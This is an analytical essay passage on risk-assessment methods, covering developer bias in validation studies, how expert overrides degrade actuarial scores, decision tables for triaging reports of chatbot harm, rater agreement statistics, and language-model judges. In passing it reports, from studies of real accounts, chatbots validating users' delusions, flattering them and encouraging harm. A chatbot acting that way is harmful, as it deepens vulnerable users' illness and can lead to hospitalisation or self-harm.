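The designers of a tool often publish the studies that test it, and they have reasons to hope for a good result whether or not they earn money from manuals and training. According to Palo Alto University, studies by a tool's designers have reported about twice the accuracy that independent studies have, for both actuarial and structured professional judgment (SPJ) tools. None of the 25 studies with a designer as an author disclosed the conflict of interest.

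"Twice as high" here refers to an odds ratio, not an AUC, which could not double from 0.7. The odds ratio compares how often the tool flagged people who went on to offend with how often it flagged those who did not. Doubling it from 3 to 6 corresponds very roughly to raising the AUC from 0.67 to 0.76. That increase is larger than almost any difference between actuarial tools and SPJ in the reviews above.

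Guy looked for the same effect and did not find it. The average AUC for SPJ tools was 0.67 when an author of the original tool had taken part in the study and 0.68 when no author or translator had. For actuarial tools the averages were 0.69 and 0.66, but designers had taken part in only eight of those samples. A recent review of tools that police officers use did find evidence of the effect (Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage for health and crime outcomes*). Burghart reports in *Risk assessment at the policing stage* that the review covered 29 studies and 256,125 people, that the average AUC was 0.67, and that accuracy was notably higher in developers' own studies than in independent ones.

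On balance, I expect any study by a tool's developers to overstate its accuracy somewhat. Stephen Hart, for example, co-wrote both an SPJ guide called the Risk for Sexual Violence Protocol and a study that tested it alongside two actuarial tools. Palo Alto University's *When Assessing Sexual Violence, Guided Clinical Decision Making Can Outperform Algorithms* presents that study as a success for guided judgment. The study may be sound, but it should count for less until somebody else repeats it. This bias probably doesn't explain the overall tie between the methods, however, since Ogonah and colleagues found the same average accuracy for the HCR-20 and the VRAG when they counted only independent studies. An AI company that builds an incident score and reports its accuracy will have the same conflict of interest.

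### Different outcomes and follow-up periods

Studies of the same tool often measure different things. In the VRAG-R review, follow-up ranged from 28 days to almost 18 years, and some researchers counted sexual offences as violence while others excluded them. Au and colleagues found similar average accuracy for follow-ups shorter and longer than five years, so follow-up length alone may not matter much.

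It seems to matter whether a study follows everyone for the same length of time. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found an average d of 0.81 for the Static-99 in studies with a fixed follow-up period and 0.65 in studies where the period varied. If researchers follow one man for six months and another for ten years, the first may count as not reoffending only because they stopped watching too early. A high score that correctly predicted his offence would then be counted as an error.

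Incomplete records can also lower a tool's apparent accuracy. The Static-99's average d was 0.94 in British studies and 0.58 in Canadian ones, equivalent to AUCs of about 0.75 and 0.66. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon suggest that Britain's more complete national criminal records may be part of the reason. This difference between countries is larger than the usual difference between actuarial tools and structured professional judgment (SPJ). A chatbot company would have less complete records than either country because it can't see hospital files.

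Some researchers compare ratings with violence that has already happened. Guy found an average AUC of 0.75 in these studies and 0.67 in those that followed people forward in time. A company could easily make the same mistake by testing a new guide on its closed cases. Reviewers who know that a user ended up in hospital will tend to find warning signs in his transcript, and the guide will seem more accurate than it is.

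### What an AUC near 0.7 means for one user

Psychologists often call an AUC of 0.71 or more "large", but this is a convention for comparing studies and it doesn't tell a reviewer how far to trust a result. Imagine 1,000 reported users, 300 of whom will come to further harm. Assume again that scores follow bell curves, and that the company flags everyone above a cut-off chosen so that the tool makes the same proportion of errors in both groups. With an AUC of 0.70, it will correctly flag about 64% of the users who come to harm and wrongly flag about 36% of the others:

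0.64 × 300 = 192 correct flags

0.36 × 700 = 252 false alarms

Of the 444 flagged users, about 43% come to harm. Of the 556 whom the tool did not flag, 108 come to harm, or 19%. The tool's result therefore changes the reviewer's estimate from 30% for any user to 43% for a flagged user or 19% for an unflagged one. The table repeats the calculation for three AUCs, without rounding the intermediate results.

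| AUC | Typical of | Harm among flagged users | Harm among other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Unstructured judgment in Guy's review | 35% | 25% |
| 0.67 | Actuarial tools in Guy's review | 41% | 21% |
| 0.70 | A slightly better tool of either kind | 44% | 19% |

A company that now relies on its reviewers' impressions would therefore gain something by adopting either structured method, but much less by switching from one to the other. None of these results would justify a drastic step on its own. A 44% risk is a good reason to telephone someone, but more than half of the flagged users would have been fine, as would nearly all of those flagged for a rarer outcome such as suicide.

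The percentages in the table also assume that 30% of users come to harm. Researchers rarely check whether a tool's probabilities are right for a new group. Only one of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed reported calibration. SPJ guides avoid the problem by not giving probabilities.

In the invented case, the man's risk of further harm was high according to the six-item score and moderate according to the SPJ guide. We can't tell from this research which rating to believe, because nobody has tested either tool and the established tools they imitate are about equally accurate. The company could find out for its own users at little extra cost by having its reviewers record both the total score and the summary rating for every case before they learn the outcome. Someone other than the tools' designers would then compare both with what had happened to each user six months later.

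## Whether experts improve a score when they may change it

A company that records both a total score and a summary risk rating will sometimes find that they disagree, as they did for the man in the invented case. A common compromise is to let a rule produce the first answer and allow an expert to override it. *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments* describes overrides this way. It comes from MHS, which publishes the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), an actuarial tool that many North American prisons and probation services use. In practice, experts who change a score usually make it less accurate, even though overrides seem sensible because they let experts account for important facts that the score ignores.

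### What happens when assessors override

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use in structured risk* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight actuarial tools for adult and young offenders. In the studies that analysed overridden offenders separately, the average AUC for those offenders was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after it, so the assessors' changes removed almost half of the score's advantage over guessing. The first figure is about what actuarial tools achieve with offenders generally, which suggests that assessors were not picking out the people for whom the score worked badly. Both figures cover only people whose category changed, so an organisation that overrides one case in ten will lose much less accuracy across all its cases.

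Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, also found that assessors made the LS/CMI's predictions worse, especially for sexual offenders, by raising risk levels much more often than they lowered them. The assessors relied partly on characteristics unrelated to risk. The unaltered score predicted sexual offenders' general reoffending with an AUC of 0.77, and their violent and sexual reoffending with an AUC of 0.74.

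The largest study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), covers 259,571 people supervised by US federal probation officers. The officers used the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a 15-item actuarial tool that sorts people into four risk levels. They overrode the level in 10.6% of cases, and about 99% of these overrides raised it. The table shows how many of the people whose level was overridden were at each level before and after the change, and what share of them were arrested again within two years.

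| Level | Arrest rate by original level | Arrest rate by new level | People at original level | People at new level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% | 12,766 | 175 |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% | 9,452 | 5,503 |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% | 5,229 | 4,801 |
| High | 18.2% | 16.9% | 33 | 17,001 |

Before the overrides, people at the moderate level were four times as likely to be arrested again as people at the low level. After the overrides, the moderate and high levels had the same arrest rate, and the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

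### How raising levels spoils the ranking

The overrides changed the order because officers moved people by different numbers of levels, and nobody could go higher than the top level. Raising everyone by one level would have left the order almost the same. Nearly half of the low-risk people whom officers overrode went up three levels, which put them alongside people with much higher risk scores. Two people at the same level are tied, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking when calculating the AUC. If officers put everyone at the high level, every pair would be tied and the AUC would be 0.5, even if some of those people were dangerous.

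Federal policy let officers raise the risk level of people convicted of sexual offences regardless of their score, and 93% of the people whose scores were overridden for this reason ended up at the high level. The AUC for this group fell from 0.66 to 0.51. When officers gave their own reasons for an override, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.63. Much of the lost accuracy in the federal system therefore came from a crude policy, and less from officers' judgments about individuals. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by giving top priority to every report that mentions suicide. Reviewers could then not use the priority level to tell a user with a plan for suicide tonight from one who asked about a character in a novel.

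The officers' own reasons still did not improve the forecasts. More than half concerned things the score already measured, and the most common was drug or alcohol problems. Cohen and colleagues call this double-counting. In the invented case, a reviewer would double-count if she raised the man's category because he had hardly slept, since lost sleep had already added two points to his score.

Some officers raised a person's level because the case would take more work, for example when the person had to wear a location monitor. Quebec research cited by MHS suggests that assessors sometimes override a forecast to get the supervision they prefer, and may give too much weight to rare but terrible outcomes. An incident reviewer might similarly rate a suicide as likely because it would be so bad. Rating severity, likelihood and priority separately would let the reviewer record that concern without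 raising the likelihood rating.

Experts' tendency to raise risk levels does not fully explain why overrides reduce accuracy. Cohen and colleagues describe a Canadian study in which 144 of 237 overrides lowered the risk level, but the AUC for the overridden people still fell. In another study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, overrides reduced accuracy, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

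Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism* describes a more careful procedure in Minnesota's prisons, where a committee reviewed each sexual offender's score before release. The committee included a treatment professional, a police representative and a specialist in services for victims. It could consider facts that might justify changing a score, such as a debilitating illness or a stated intention to reoffend. It changed the risk level in about half of cases, and its predictions were worse than the score's. However, only 26 of the 650 offenders in the study were rearrested for a sexual offence within four years, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

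### Whether closer supervision explains the result

Closer supervision might have prevented some offences and so made officers' correct forecasts look wrong, just as treatment can make a clinician's correct forecast look wrong. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because 15.0% of the people whose risk levels were overridden had a new arrest, whether they are grouped by original or adjusted level. But the overall rate would be the same under either grouping, because it covers the same people and the same arrests.

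An earlier federal study found that people whose risk level officers had overridden reoffended about as often as others with the same original level. The officers may have been wrong about these people, or they may have been right and the extra supervision prevented some reoffending. The fall in AUC may therefore exaggerate how badly officers forecast. Supervision probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because so many of the reasons officers recorded for their overrides were poor.

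### Evidence that judgment adds information

*The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk* (Chevalier, 2017) provides the best evidence in favour of experts. It covers 69 samples (10,871 people in total) in which assessors had used a structured professional judgment guide and researchers had tested both the total score and the summary risk rating. The average AUC was 0.698 for total scores and 0.701 for summary ratings. The difference was statistically significant in only eight samples, of which five favoured the rating and three the total.

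For 23 of these samples, with 3,684 people, Chevalier could also test whether the rating helped to predict the outcome once the total was known. It did, with an average odds ratio of 1.96 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 2.51). If two patients have the same total, but one is rated moderate and the other high, the second has almost twice the odds of offending. For example, if the first patient's risk is 20%, his odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The second patient's odds are then 0.25 × 1.96 = 0.49, a risk of about 33%.

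The HCR-20 total also added information to the rating, with an odds ratio of 1.09 per point. The total can reach 40, and at these rates a difference of about eight points would change the odds as much as one step in the rating.

Researchers might have published this kind of analysis only when it favoured the ratings. Chevalier reduced this problem by asking them for unpublished results, and found no sign that the published ones were more favourable. Results varied a lot between samples, and the rating made a statistically significant contribution in only 11 of the 23. Ratings were also less accurate in everyday practice (average AUC 0.66) than in assessments done for research (0.71). The gap was similar for totals.

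### How both findings can be true

A rating can contain information that the score lacks and still be no better than the score on its own. In the samples where Chevalier could check, totals and ratings had an average correlation of .72, so they overlapped heavily but not completely. Suppose each has an AUC of 0.70, which is equivalent to a d of about 0.74. If a company puts them on the same scale and averages them, and the correlation within each group is r, the average has

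d = 0.74 × √(2 / (1 + r))

With r = .72, d rises to 0.80, an AUC of about 0.71. This small gain comes from keeping both the score and the rating. A company that replaced the score with the rating would stay at an AUC of 0.70.

An override replaces the score, so once a reviewer has moved a case from low to high, the final category no longer shows that the score was low. Overrides also differ from the ratings in Chevalier's samples. SPJ assessors rate everyone using the same list of factors, while probation officers changed only the cases that bothered them, nearly always in the same direction. Chevalier's result therefore supports using a careful rating alongside a score, but it doesn't show that overrides help.

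The evidence against overrides comes from tools that researchers had tested on real outcomes. Nobody has tested a score for chatbot harm that way, so overriding one may lose less accuracy. A score with Dawes's crude weights could still work well, but only if its designers know whether each item indicates more or less harm, which is less likely for a new kind of harm. A company therefore has more reason to allow overrides in the first year than after it has followed up several hundred cases.

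### Designs that limit what judgment can change

The simplest design treats the expert's opinion as one more item in the formula, as in the 1941 scale that Grove and Meehl describe. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used such a rule in the Israeli army in the 1950s, as he recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He told interviewers to score recruits on six traits, one at a time, and planned to add up the scores. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, so he also let them close their eyes after scoring the traits, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall rating. That rating predicted performance about as well as the sum of the six traits. Kahneman gave the two equal weight in the final score, so the interviewers' intuition could not cancel the trait scores.

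*Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, proposes a method that doesn't use a formula to reach the final decision. In their "mediating assessments protocol", a group facing a large decision, such as whether to buy another company, first lists the separate questions that matter. Different people answer each question as independently as possible, comparing the case with similar ones where they can. The group then discusses one answer at a time, and members write down their own ratings before and after each discussion. Nobody argues for a final decision until the group has finished the list, when members may use their intuition.

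This method is close to SPJ, but it does more to stop a first impression from influencing every later rating. For a chatbot report, one reviewer could assess the user's vulnerability without seeing the transcript, while another assessed the chatbot's replies without knowing that the user had gone into hospital. The method needs several people and a meeting, so it would suit a death or a disputed case better than hundreds of routine reports.

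Computer security has a quicker design. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) as an alternative to ranking software flaws by their CVSS scores. The version that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses asks four questions:

- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw?
- Could they automate the attack?
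- How much control of the system would they gain?
- How much would an attack harm the organisation's essential work or the public?

Each question has two or three possible answers, which makes 36 combinations. A decision tree assigns every combination to one of four responses, from routine updating to immediate action.

Analysts use judgment to answer the questions, and the agency used judgment to assign a response to each combination of answers. But an analyst working on a particular flaw doesn't choose the response directly. Unlike a simple sum, a tree can also let a factor matter in some combinations and not in others. It has the same weakness as any formula when analysts disagree about an answer, and the people who wrote the tree may have chosen the wrong responses.

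### A decision table for chatbot reports

The SSVC design could work for deciding how soon to respond to a chatbot report. In the untested example below, the reviewer uses the SPJ guide to rate the likelihood of further harm, and separately judges whether that harm could be serious, meaning it could kill someone or put them in hospital. The reviewer then reads the deadline from the table.

| Danger within days? | Likelihood of further harm | Could it be serious? | Respond within |
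|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Either | The same day |
| No | High | Yes | Two days |
| No | High | No | One week |
| No | Moderate | Yes | One week |
| No | Moderate | No | One month |
| No | Low | Yes | One month |
| No | Low | No | No contact; keep on file |

The man in the invented case had a moderate rating for further harm and a low rating for imminent harm. He could be hospitalized again, so the table gives the company one week.

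Now suppose his partner calls to report that the hospital will discharge him tomorrow and that he has asked for his laptop. The table has no question about discharge dates, and the reviewer didn't know the date when she rated him. She may shorten the deadline to two days, but she has to write down the new fact, how she knows it, and why her original answers don't already cover it. She could write:

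> His partner says he will be discharged tomorrow, but the hospital has not confirmed it. My earlier rating assumed that he would stay for at least another week. If the hospital postpones his discharge, the rating should assume one week again.

She could not cite the chatbot's "extreme" flattery as a reason to shorten the deadline, because she had already considered the flattery when she rated him. If she thinks she rated it too low, she should correct the rating and explain the correction, and the company should log that change too. Otherwise reviewers could get around the limits on overrides by adjusting their answers. Cohen and colleagues warn that probation officers might manipulate scores in this way if their agency banned overrides completely.

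According to Palo Alto University, the Minnesota researchers proposed limiting which cases staff may override and how far they may move them. A chatbot company could let a reviewer move a case one step in the table and require a second reviewer's approval for any larger change. In urgent cases, the first reviewer could act immediately and get approval afterwards.

The company should keep the table's original answer next to the changed one and count overrides in each direction. Suppose reviewers handle 400 reports in three months, shortening the deadline in 30 and lengthening it in 10. They would have overridden 7.5% of reports upward and 2.5% downward, or 10% overall. MHS says the LS/CMI manual recommends overriding fewer than 10% of cases, and Cohen and colleagues mention a suggested limit of 2% to 3%. Both limits come from advice on using the tools, not from research into the best rate,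 so a company should treat them as a reason to review its cases, not as a quota.

If reviewers shorten 38 deadlines and lengthen two, they may be overcautious or the table may be too lenient. Their written reasons would help to show which. If many of the reasons mention an approaching discharge, the company should add a question about it to the table so that reviewers no longer need to override the deadline for that reason.

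A better test would be to follow users up and compare those whose deadlines reviewers had shortened with those who had the same original deadline and no override. If both groups came to further harm equally often, the overrides might have added nothing, or the quicker response might have prevented some harm. To separate these explanations, the company could ask reviewers to record some proposed changes without applying them, but only where the choice is between one week and one month and nobody seems to be in immediate danger. It could then check whether the reviewers had recognised a higher risk, without a quicker response affecting the outcome.

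## Whether reviewers reach the same classification

A decision table always gives the same deadline for the same answers, but two reviewers may answer its questions differently. If one reviewer thinks the man in the invented case is moderately likely to come to further harm and another thinks it highly likely, the company will contact him within a week or within two days, depending on which reviewer handles the case.

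Forensic psychologists have measured this kind of disagreement for decades. Assessors agree closely on historical items, such as past convictions, less closely on clinical items, such as insight, and least on items about the future, such as how a patient will cope after release. They agree less in everyday practice than in research, where they share files and training and know someone will check their ratings. They agree even less when opposing sides in a court case hire them.

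### Agreement on real reports

The evidence closest to an incident reviewer's work comes from Morrin and colleagues. Two clinicians coded each of the 185 accounts that the Human Line Project had collected, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows how much the pairs agreed before the third clinician intervened.

| What the clinicians coded | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 100% | 1.00 |
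| Self-harm | 99.5% | 0.92 |
| Admission to hospital | 89.2% | 0.74 |
| Delusions | 70.8% | 0.52 |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 73.5% | 0.52 |
| Chatbot challenged the person's beliefs | 95.1% | 0.45 |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 83.8% | 0.44 |
| First episode of a mental illness | 74.1% | 0.35 |
| Recovery | 77.8% | 0.35 |
| Harm to others | 93.5% | 0.27 |

The clinicians agreed most on events that a document could confirm, such as a death or a hospital admission. They agreed only moderately on what the chatbot had done, which reviewers most need to know to judge its contribution to the harm. The clinicians had only the person's description of the chatbot's behaviour, so reviewers who can read the transcript might agree more.

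The reviewers also often disagreed about whether the illness was the person's first. In the invented case, such a disagreement would probably lead to another about the chatbot's role. Part of the cause must be that the form for relatives didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. Morrin and colleagues similarly attribute the kappa of 0.52 for delusions to short accounts that did not always describe how firmly the person held a belief or whether they had tested it against reality.

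A kappa of 0.52 is not unusual in psychiatry. Field trials of DSM-5, the main American diagnostic manual, found kappas between 0.20 and 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. The ordinary form of kappa also treats every disagreement as equally serious. A disagreement between "present" and "possibly mentioned" counted as much as one between "present" and "explicitly absent", so the clinicians may have agreed more closely than the table shows.

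### Why 93.5% agreement can mean very little

Raw agreement was as high for harm to others as for lost sleep, but kappa was far lower because harm to others was rare. The counts below are invented and reduce the four codes to "marked" and "not marked", but they come close to the published figures for both. In each column, the two raters disagree about 12 accounts, six marked only by one rater and six only by the other.

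| | Harm to others | Lost sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters mark the account | 3 | 29 |
| Only one rater marks it | 12 | 12 |
| Neither rater marks it | 170 | 144 |
| Raw agreement | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.7% | 69.3% |
| Kappa | 0.30 | 0.79 |

For harm to others, each rater marks 9 of the 185 accounts, or 4.9%, and leaves 95.1% unmarked. If the raters marked accounts at random at these rates, both would leave an account unmarked 90.5% of the time and both would mark it 0.2% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 90.7%, and

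kappa = (0.935 − 0.907) / (1 − 0.907) = 0.30

Nearly all of the raters' agreement on harm to others comes from the 170 accounts that neither of them marked as describing it. They agreed on only three of the 15 accounts that at least one of them marked. For lost sleep, they agreed on 29 of the 41 accounts that at least one of them marked.

If one rater never marks harm to others and a careful colleague marks it in nine of 185 accounts, they agree on the other 176, or 95.1%. That is higher than the agreement between the two conscientious raters, but the kappa is 0 because the first rater marked no cases.

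A low kappa for a rare harm doesn't prove that reviewers are bad at recognising it. Morrin and colleagues' final coding found harm to others in only five accounts, which is too few to show whether reviewers can recognise it reliably. The perfect kappa for death by suicide depends on four deaths, and would have fallen from 1.00 to about 0.85 if one clinician had missed one of them.

A company that wants to know whether its reviewers recognise a rare harm should therefore test them on a batch with many cases of it, such as 30 reports with harm to others and 30 without. Chance agreement would then be about 50%, and careless reading would be easy to detect. The company should also publish the counts so outsiders can see how many cases the kappa is based on.

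### Overall ratings on a scale

Most other studies asked clinicians to rate chatbots' replies to invented users. This differs from incident review because nobody has been harmed and the whole text is available, but the clinicians have similar difficulty deciding how dangerous a reply is.

Reviewers agree poorly when they have to rate harm as a single number. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a test in which a language model plays a user with a condition such as mania or psychosis and talks to a chatbot. Twenty-seven doctors, who had an instruction sheet with worked examples, rated single exchanges from these conversations on a slider from 1 ("safe and appropriate") to 10 ("clearly harmful"). For the 104 exchanges rated by at least two doctors, the intraclass correlation was 0.31, so less than a third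 of the variation in scores came from real differences between the exchanges.

The doctors probably disagreed because they saw one message and one reply without the rest of the conversation, and because the points between 1 and 10 had no definitions. None of the ten doctors who named a specialty was a psychiatrist. Similarity among the exchanges doesn't explain the disagreement, because the researchers had chosen them to cover every level of danger, as rated by a language model, and a wide range normally raises the ICC.

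Psychiatrists using defined scales agreed no better. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales. Each scale had detailed descriptions, and the psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences. The ICC was 0.19 for the severity of potential harm and 0.16 for its likelihood, and no scale exceeded 0.30. The replies came from leading chatbots and mostly scored well, so they probably varied less than the exchanges in SIM-VAIL, which would lower the ICC. But interviews with the psychiatrists suggest that much of the disagreement was real.

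Two psychiatrists understood the scale for whether the chatbot was clear about its limits, but they scored replies differently because they disagreed about how a chatbot ought to behave. One gave a high mark only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2. The other was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When this psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one nearly always gave a 2.

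Averaging several opinions is the usual remedy for unreliable ratings. If one rater's ICC is r, the average of k raters has

ICC = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For severity, averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the ICC from 0.19 to 0.41. Reaching 0.75 would take about 13 psychiatrists, which few companies would pay for on a routine report. Averaging would also hide the disagreement without settling it. Jafari and colleagues point out that an average of incompatible standards may match nobody's clinical judgment, and they recommend training AI systems in ways that preserve the disagreement. An incident team has to put each report in one category, so it can't preserve the disagreement. It would do better to choose one standard, write it down and ask every reviewer to apply it, including those who would have chosen another.

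The psychiatrists hardly distinguished between severity and likelihood, as their ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.91. Separate boxes for severity and likelihood on an incident form therefore do not guarantee that reviewers will judge the two separately.

### Forms with defined items

Spring Health, a mental health company, had much better results after it redesigned its test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports on an early version. Fifteen clinicians with little training rated simulated conversations on five aspects, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it took appropriate action. The ratings ranged from "best practice" to "actively damaging". Depending on the aspect, two clinicians gave the same conversation the same rating only 36% to 48% of the time.

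Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested a revised version. Six clinicians received training and practice, and used a form with 30 defined items. Three of them rated each of 90 conversations, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77.

It would be a mistake to read this as a rise from about 40% to 77%. The early figures are raw matches, while alpha corrects for chance. For the revised version, raw agreement can be worked out from the published counts. The clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 pairs of ratings, or 17.0%, so they matched 83% of the time. If they had chosen ratings at random, in the proportions they actually used, they would have disagreed 72.2% of the time. Alpha compares these two rates:

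alpha = 1 − 0.170 / 0.722 ≈ 0.77

The early version looks worse after the same correction. Its clinicians matched 43% of the time overall. They chose "best practice" for 46% of their ratings, "actively damaging" for 7%, and two other options for the remaining 47%. Depending on how those two divided the 47%, chance would have produced matches between 33% and 44% of the time. The corrected figure was therefore between about 0 and 0.15, so the clinicians agreed hardly more than if they had chosen at random.

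This is a large improvement, but Spring Health changed many things at once, so nobody can say which change mattered most. It rewrote the rating guide, trained the clinicians, gave them feedback after every 30 conversations and used a smaller group. All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, so clinicians elsewhere might apply the same form differently.

The revised form also has a rule that the worst applicable item determines the rating. One disputed item can therefore move a chatbot's rating from the best category to the worst. This may be why the most common disagreement, 27.5% of the total, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". A company that gives top priority to any report with a single alarming feature can expect its reviewers to split in the same way.

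Defined items do not always produce this much agreement. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ten clinicians assessed 30 simulated conversations between chatbots and teenagers against 22 safety criteria. Three clinicians assessed each conversation, and alpha was 0.55. Much of the disagreement came from having to decide whether each criterion applied before rating the chatbot on it. The clinicians also found it hard to tell a partial failure from a complete one. In 46 of 658 cases, all three clinicians gave different answers. Security analysts have similar trouble with CVSS, whose questions also come with written definitions.

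In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) used disagreements to improve their rules. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology read 94 messages from users and decided which of four safety checks applied to each. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.88 for the check on medication advice (based on only five positive cases), 0.72 for the check against reinforcing self-harm or disordered eating, 0.59 for the need to offer a crisis line, and 0.50 for the need to refer the user to a professional. The trainees chose the same level of severity for 59 of the 94 messages (kappa 0.51) and were within one level of each other on 89.

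One dispute showed that the rule did not specify whether self-injury without suicidal intent should trigger the offer of a crisis line. One trainee decided in writing that it should, and the team added this to the rule. An incident team could likewise treat its disagreements as a list of definitions that need work.

Lyu and colleagues' final labels reflect less consensus than they might seem to. The trainees agreed fully on 41 messages, and for 52 of the others the team used the more experienced trainee's answer. Testing a computer program against these labels therefore largely measures how often it agrees with that trainee.

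### Fewer categories

Reviewers find it easier to agree when they have fewer options. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that language models recommend, had two people code each response. Their alpha was 0.84 when they only had to decide whether the model advised against a treatment, and 0.61 when they had to choose between four positions, including "neutral" and "mixed". In an earlier round, nearly all their disagreements were about whether a model had recommended a treatment or mentioned it neutrally. The researchers then clarified that distinction, and agreement was somewhat higher in the next round, which used different responses.

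Reviewers also have trouble agreeing on levels of severity. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, 151 in all. Pairs of clinicians gave the same answer 89% of the time overall, but only 75% of the time when rating the severity of the user's risk, and 66% when rating the severity of suicide risk. These are raw percentages, so some of the matches were due to chance. The clinicians matched 98% of the time on items about the chatbot's clinical judgment, but the chatbots tested almost always did well on those items, so there was little to disagree about.

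An incident team could reduce disagreement by merging risk levels that lead to the same action. If the company would telephone the user whether the risk was moderate or high, its reviewers don't need to decide between the two.

### Whether adding up the items helps

A formula can produce close totals even when reviewers disagree about individual items, because their disagreements partly cancel. Suppose a score has six items on the same scale, each with an ICC of 0.50, and each item has a correlation of 0.20 with the others. If each item has a variance of 1, half of that is error. The variance of the total is 6 + 6 × 5 × 0.20 = 12, and the error in it is 6 × 0.50 = 3. The ICC of the total is therefore

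1 − 3 / 12 = 0.75

Numeric scoring thus has the advantage that six mediocre items can give a fairly reliable total, but this requires the errors on different items to be independent. If one reviewer is stricter than another about everything, as some of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists were, the differences add up instead of cancelling out. Cut-offs also lose some of the gain, because two reviewers who give the man in the invented case totals of 8 and 9 are close on a 12-point scale but would put him in different categories.

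SPJ reviewers can also disagree when they give the summary rating, even if they rated every item the same. But a reviewer who rated an item differently from her colleague might realise that it hardly matters in this case and reach the same conclusion. None of the chatbot studies compares totals with summary ratings for the same cases. They do suggest that reviewers should rate defined items before giving an overall opinion, which both methods require.

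### Language-model judges

A company with thousands of reports may want to classify some of them with a language-model judge, an AI model that applies a rating guide to a conversation or report. In most of these studies, agreement between the judges and clinicians seems higher than agreement among the clinicians.

| Study | Measure | Clinicians or coders with one another | Judge with clinicians or coders |
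|---|---|---|---|
| Belli and colleagues, early version | Raw matches | 36% to 48% | 41% to 60% |
| Bentley and colleagues, revised version | Alpha | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Correlation | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Mock and colleagues | Alpha | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Vowels and colleagues | Raw matches | 89% | 94% |
| *Curbside Chatbots*, four positions | Alpha | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Some of this advantage comes from how the researchers made the comparison. Bentley, Mock and Vowels and their colleagues compared the judge with the clinicians' majority or consensus, but compared each clinician with other individuals. A majority is easier to match because it is wrong less often than an individual. Suppose three clinicians answer a yes-or-no question, and each independently has an 80% chance of being right. Any given pair will agree 68% of the time. A fourth, equally accurate clinician will agree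 with the majority of the three 74% of the time, and so will appear to be better than the others. When Bentley and colleagues instead counted the judge as one more individual rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone.

The result from SIM-VAIL is more favourable to judges, because it compares the judge with individual doctors. If each doctor's rating combines a view shared by all the doctors with that doctor's own error, a correlation of 0.41 between doctors implies that each doctor's ratings correlate at √0.41, or 0.64, with the shared view. The judge's correlation with individual doctors was 0.49, so its correlation with the shared view would be 0.49 / 0.64, or about 0.77. On these assumptions, the judge was a better guide to the doctors' shared view than a typical doctor was, though that view may still have been wrong.

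A rare category also inflated raw agreement for Mock and colleagues' judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of the cases that had a majority, but alpha was only 0.63. Most of the answers were "does not apply", and the two figures together imply that chance would have produced about 76% agreement. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was among the newest models in any of these studies, and another recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, matched 89% of the time with an alpha of 0.52, so a company can't assume that a newer model will solve the problem.

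### Agreement without accuracy

If reviewers disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, provided the question has a right answer. The clinicians who read the Human Line Project accounts gave different codes for belief validation 26.5% of the time, so their average error rate was at least 13%. High agreement does not show that reviewers are rarely wrong, because they may all make the same mistake.

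Spring Health's early judge rated the chatbot's behaviour as "best practice" 88% of the time, while clinicians did so 46% of the time. The clinicians chose "actively damaging" for 7% of their ratings, and the judge never chose it. Even so, the judge matched individual clinicians slightly more often than they matched one another. Clinicians also chose "best practice" often, so a judge that chose it at random 88% of the time would have matched about 40% of their ratings on that option alone (0.88 × 0.46). A company that looked only at the match rate might have adopted a judge that could not detect harm.

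For incident review, it is more useful to know how many dangerous cases a judge misses than to know its alpha. In the revised test, the four judges had good alphas but missed between 15% and 23% of the behaviour that the clinicians' consensus rated as having high potential for harm. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and a current model might miss less.

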